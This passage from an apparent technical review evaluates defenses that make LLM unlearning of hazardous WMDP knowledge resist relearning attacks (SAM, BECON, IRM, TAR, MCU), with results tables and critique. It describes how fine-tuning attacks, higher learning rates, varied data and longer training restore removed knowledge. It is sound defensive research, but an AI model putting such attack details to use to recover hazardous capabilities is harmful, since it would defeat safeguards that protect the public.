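| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
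| NPO+SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| NPO, averaged weights | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% | 46% |
| GradDiff | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% | 43% |
| GradDiff+SAM | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% | 46% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| RMU+SAM | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% | 57% |

SAM greatly reduced recovery from 20 samples, but with 60 samples NPO+SAM still returned most of the way to the original model's 64%. Adding SAM lowered MMLU by two points, on top of the drop of about 14 from NPO itself. SAM helped RMU much less, which Fan and colleagues attribute to RMU changing only three layers, whereas the attack can change all of them.

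Averaging the weights from several points in training, which involves no simulated attack, resisted relearning from 20 samples almost as well as SAM and kept four more points on MMLU. It held up much worse over three passes of relearning.

Variety in the attacker's data seems to matter for NPO+SAM, which reached 41% after three passes over 20 samples and 55% after one pass over 60, the same amount of training. Plain NPO reached 63% in both cases. An attacker with thousands of biology papers would not need to repeat samples.

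SAM also protected NPO against optimized prompts. These caused a large recovery in the plain NPO model but none in the NPO+SAM model.

### Flattening the attacker's own loss

One weakness of NPO+SAM is that NPO's loss can become flat just because its weight on text that has already become unlikely shrinks toward zero. An attacker normally minimizes the ordinary prediction loss, which has no such weight and may still be steep. Plots by Fan and colleagues show that SAM also makes the prediction loss smoother, but the objective doesn't require it.

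BECON, which Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, works on the attacker's loss directly. It adds three terms to NPO:

Total loss = F + λR + λ₁P + λ₂m − λ₃M

P measures how much one step of length ρ would lower the prediction loss on hazardous text, with extra weight on the examples whose loss changes most. Reducing P moves the model to a region where this loss is nearly flat, so the attacker's first step lowers the loss only slightly.

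The other two terms, m and M, target the curvature of the loss. The program splits each batch of hazardous text into parts, computes a gradient for each part, and uses the smallest squared length (m) and the largest (M) as rough substitutes for the lowest and highest curvature. Gradient descent is slow when these curvatures are far apart, because a step small enough for the most curved direction makes little progress in the least curved one. The estimate is very crude in the WMDP experiment, which split batches of four passages into two parts. P and M also conflict, because P rewards small gradients and M rewards a large one.

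On Zephyr-7B, plain NPO and NPO+BECON both started at 26% on WMDP-Bio. After three epochs (passes over the relearning data), plain NPO rose to 51%, while NPO+BECON stayed at 26%. With 60 relearning samples, plain NPO reached 63% and NPO+BECON reached 36%. In the SAM study, plain NPO also reached 63% with 60 samples, and NPO+SAM reached 55%. BECON may therefore be the stronger defense, but the two teams trained and attacked different models.

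The main WMDP results for BECON don't include MMLU scores, which is a serious omission because a badly damaged model might also relearn slowly. Nguyen and colleagues measured general ability when they used BECON to protect the safety training of Llama-2-7B. MMLU fell only from 45.7% to 45.1%, but accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%.

SAM and BECON both train against a step of length 0.01, which is tiny compared with a real attack. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes all seven billion weights with Adam, the usual optimizer, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Adam's first step changes each weight by about 10⁻⁵, so its total length is about

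10⁻⁵ × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.84

That is more than 80 times the distance the defender prepared for, so any protection must come from flatness that happens to extend much further. Simply raising ρ doesn't solve this, because larger simulated attacks also disrupt unlearning. When Fan and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.1 on the MUSE books, the score on material the model should have kept fell from 35 to 24.

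### Stability under unrelated fine-tuning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, defend against ordinary customers rather than attackers with biology papers. They borrow from invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for a model that is optimal in several training environments at once. They treat an unrelated fine-tuning task as an environment and add a penalty:

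Total loss = F + λR + γ(dL/dw)², evaluated at w = 1

L is the loss on the unrelated task after multiplying the model's output by a number w, and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the penalty. If the derivative is zero, slightly rescaling the output wouldn't improve the model on that task. The researchers hoped that fine-tuning on the task would then not undo the unlearning. They mostly used GSM8K, the arithmetic problems, as the task. Adding two more tasks brought no benefit.

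A zero derivative with respect to one number is a weak condition. A model can meet it and still have plenty to learn, and NPO+IRM models learned new tasks about as well as plain NPO models. To explain the resistance to relearning, Wang and colleagues point to the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. The plain NPO model's weights moved partly back along the path that unlearning had taken (a cosine of −0.41), while the NPO+IRM model's weights moved almost at right angles to it (0.09). This comparison is from one case and doesn't explain why the penalty had this effect.

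Zephyr-7B models were fine-tuned separately on six unrelated tasks, and their WMDP accuracy was averaged a quarter of the way through, halfway and at the end. Plain NPO went from 48% to 53%, while NPO+IRM stayed at 44%. Four points of the final nine-point gap were therefore present at the start. Plain NPO is also a weak baseline, since at 48% it still has more than half of the original model's margin above chance. The IRM penalty lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.7% to 55.5%.

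The same penalty worked better with RMU, which scrambles representations. Unrelated fine-tuning raised plain RMU from 32% to 58%, but raised RMU+IRM only from 32% to 35%, and RMU+IRM kept 57.6% on MMLU. Plain RMU was much less resistant to unrelated fine-tuning here than it had been on Qwen2.5-14B.

A second experiment, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, uses a stronger NPO baseline and compares IRM with two other defenses. Tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR) simulates whole fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that these attacks fail. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model to withstand simulated attacks that alter its activations. Wang and colleagues built both defenses on NPO, whereas other researchers have combined them with representation scrambling.

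| Method | WMDP before | WMDP after unrelated fine-tuning | MMLU before fine-tuning | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 71% | 62.4% | – |
| NPO | 27% | 39% | 56.8% | 15 minutes |
| NPO with LAT | 28% | 36% | 57.8% | 21 minutes |
| NPO with TAR | 28% | 30% | 58.6% | 124 hours |
| NPO+IRM | 27% | 30% | 57.7% | 2 hours |

TAR and IRM prevented most of the recovery, and neither lowered MMLU further than plain NPO did. MMLU may not capture all the damage TAR does to the model, though, since the TAR version in the twelve-method comparison produced markedly worse text than plain RMU. TAR also took five days to train. LAT helped little, but this doesn't show how RMU with LAT would perform.

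Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their Zephyr models on 60 samples from the forget set. Plain NPO rose from 48% to 63%, NPO+IRM from 44% to 50%, and NPO+SAM from 44% to 46%. RMU+SAM rose from 34% to 40%, far below the 60% in the earlier SAM experiments with the same number of samples.

The table comparing SAM with IRM may contain an error. It lists one minus accuracy, and its entries after the attack are 0.54 for NPO+SAM and 0.60 for RMU+SAM. These nearly match the accuracies in the SAM paper after 60 samples, which were 0.55 and 0.60. If accuracy was entered by mistake, SAM did worse than IRM, not better. The models could also differ, so the ranking of SAM and IRM is uncertain.

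### What happens in longer attacks

In the relearning comparison by Rosati and colleagues, NPO+SAM took 43 steps on average to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, compared with 40 for plain NPO. With three runs and a check about every ten steps, one extra check in a single run would account for this gap, so SAM made no measurable difference.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, using Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts with Llama-3.1-8B and 100 epochs of fine-tuning. On biology, accuracy rose from 25.9% to a smoothed peak of 66.7% for plain NPO, and from 29.2% to 61.9% for NPO+SAM. On cybersecurity, both peaked at about 57%, the original model's score.

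"Accuracy" in this study means the average probability the model assigns to the correct option, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from other studies. The test sets are also very small, with about 29 biology and 41 cybersecurity questions, so SAM's five-point advantage on biology amounts to one or two questions.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same weakness when they attacked their safety-trained BECON model. After five epochs of training on harmful requests, 1% of its answers were harmful. This rose to 27% after 20 epochs and 53% after 100, close to TAR's 55%. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ also increased the share of harmful answers from 1% to 34%. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. Their WMDP attack used the lower rate of 10⁻⁵ and four passages per update, so a single pass over 60 samples took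 only 15 updates.

The twelve-method comparison is more favorable and ranks the hardened variants above plain NPO. But Chongyu Fan and Sijia Liu worked on both the comparison and the SAM paper, and Liu also worked on the IRM paper, so the comparison isn't independent. The comparison also stopped after a fixed amount of relearning instead of continuing until the models recovered.

Both verdicts can be correct because they rest on different measurements. In the SAM experiments, going from 20 to 40 relearning samples raised plain NPO's accuracy from 43% to 61%. If each update used four samples, as in the BECON experiments, that is an 18-point rise in five updates. A defense that delayed recovery by only three or four updates would then look 11 to 14 points better if the attack stopped at that stage, but almost useless if judged by the number of steps needed to reach 60%. SAM's advantage after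 20 samples was 13 points, which is within that range.

This calculation combines different models and attacks, so it only shows that the results are compatible. A higher learning rate acts like a longer attack because it moves the model out of the flat region sooner. More varied data also helps the attacker. The favorable tests are fairly relevant to a company that lets customers do a little fine-tuning on unrelated data. The longer attacks are a better guide for a model whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker can continue past 15 updates.

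### Changing the directions that relearning restores slowly

Xiao and colleagues also tried to explain why relearning is so fast. They recorded a model's activations on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations varied most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning methods, including NPO, mostly changed activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor directions were smaller but lasted longer.

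Using a simplified linear model of training, they derive

Share of the change restored after T steps ≈ 1 − exp(−aσ²T)

where σ² (sigma squared) is the variance along a direction and a is a positive constant. If an attack restores 90% of the change along one direction in 10 steps, a direction with a hundredth of the variance would need 1,000 steps.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss. For RMU, the loss becomes

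F = average of ‖P(h) − cu‖²

where P(h) is the activation vector h without its components along the forget set's average activation and its leading principal components. The researchers add MCU only to methods that work on activations, never to NPO. One of these is MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the model's MLP blocks (the parts thought to store many facts) away from their original directions. They also combine MCU with an earlier technique, CIR, which filters common directions out of each weight update.

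| Method | WMDP-Bio before → after relearning | MMLU after unlearning biology | WMDP-Cyber before → after relearning | MMLU after unlearning cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0 | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.1 |
| NPO | 25.9 → 66.7 | 51.9 | 23.9 → 57.1 | 60.6 |
| NPO+SAM | 29.2 → 61.9 | 53.4 | 27.7 → 57.7 | 60.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 45.5 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU+MCU | 28.0 → 48.7 | 46.5 | 28.8 → 53.9 | 49.3 |
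| RMU+CIR+MCU | 32.2 → 39.5 | 63.5 | 31.7 → 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking+CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 64.8 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking+CIR+SAM | 25.9 → 31.4 | 64.9 | 26.2 → 28.5 | 65.3 |
| MLP Breaking+CIR+MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 64.5 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 64.7 |

Adding MCU alone to RMU lowered accuracy after relearning by only about one point. This is some evidence against the theory, because avoiding the dominant directions should have made a large difference. CIR accounts for most of the improvement in MLP Breaking, and MCU adds three to six points. Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as inconsistent, but on cybersecurity, SAM combined with CIR left less recovered knowledge than MCU did.

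The best combinations still far outperform every form of NPO in the same study. They stayed within about seven points of chance after a long attack and lost less than one point on MMLU. Plain NPO lost 13 points on MMLU when it unlearned biology, and the attack then fully restored the biology knowledge. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU also withstood a different attack, which trained the unlearned model's activations to match the original model's. After this attack, the unlearned model scored 28.0% on biology and 28.7% on cybersecurity.

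However, the task was narrower than the usual WMDP task. The forget set consisted of three short statements for each of 144 biology or 203 cybersecurity questions, so it covered the tested facts directly. The results don't show that the method could remove knowledge of a whole field by training on research papers.
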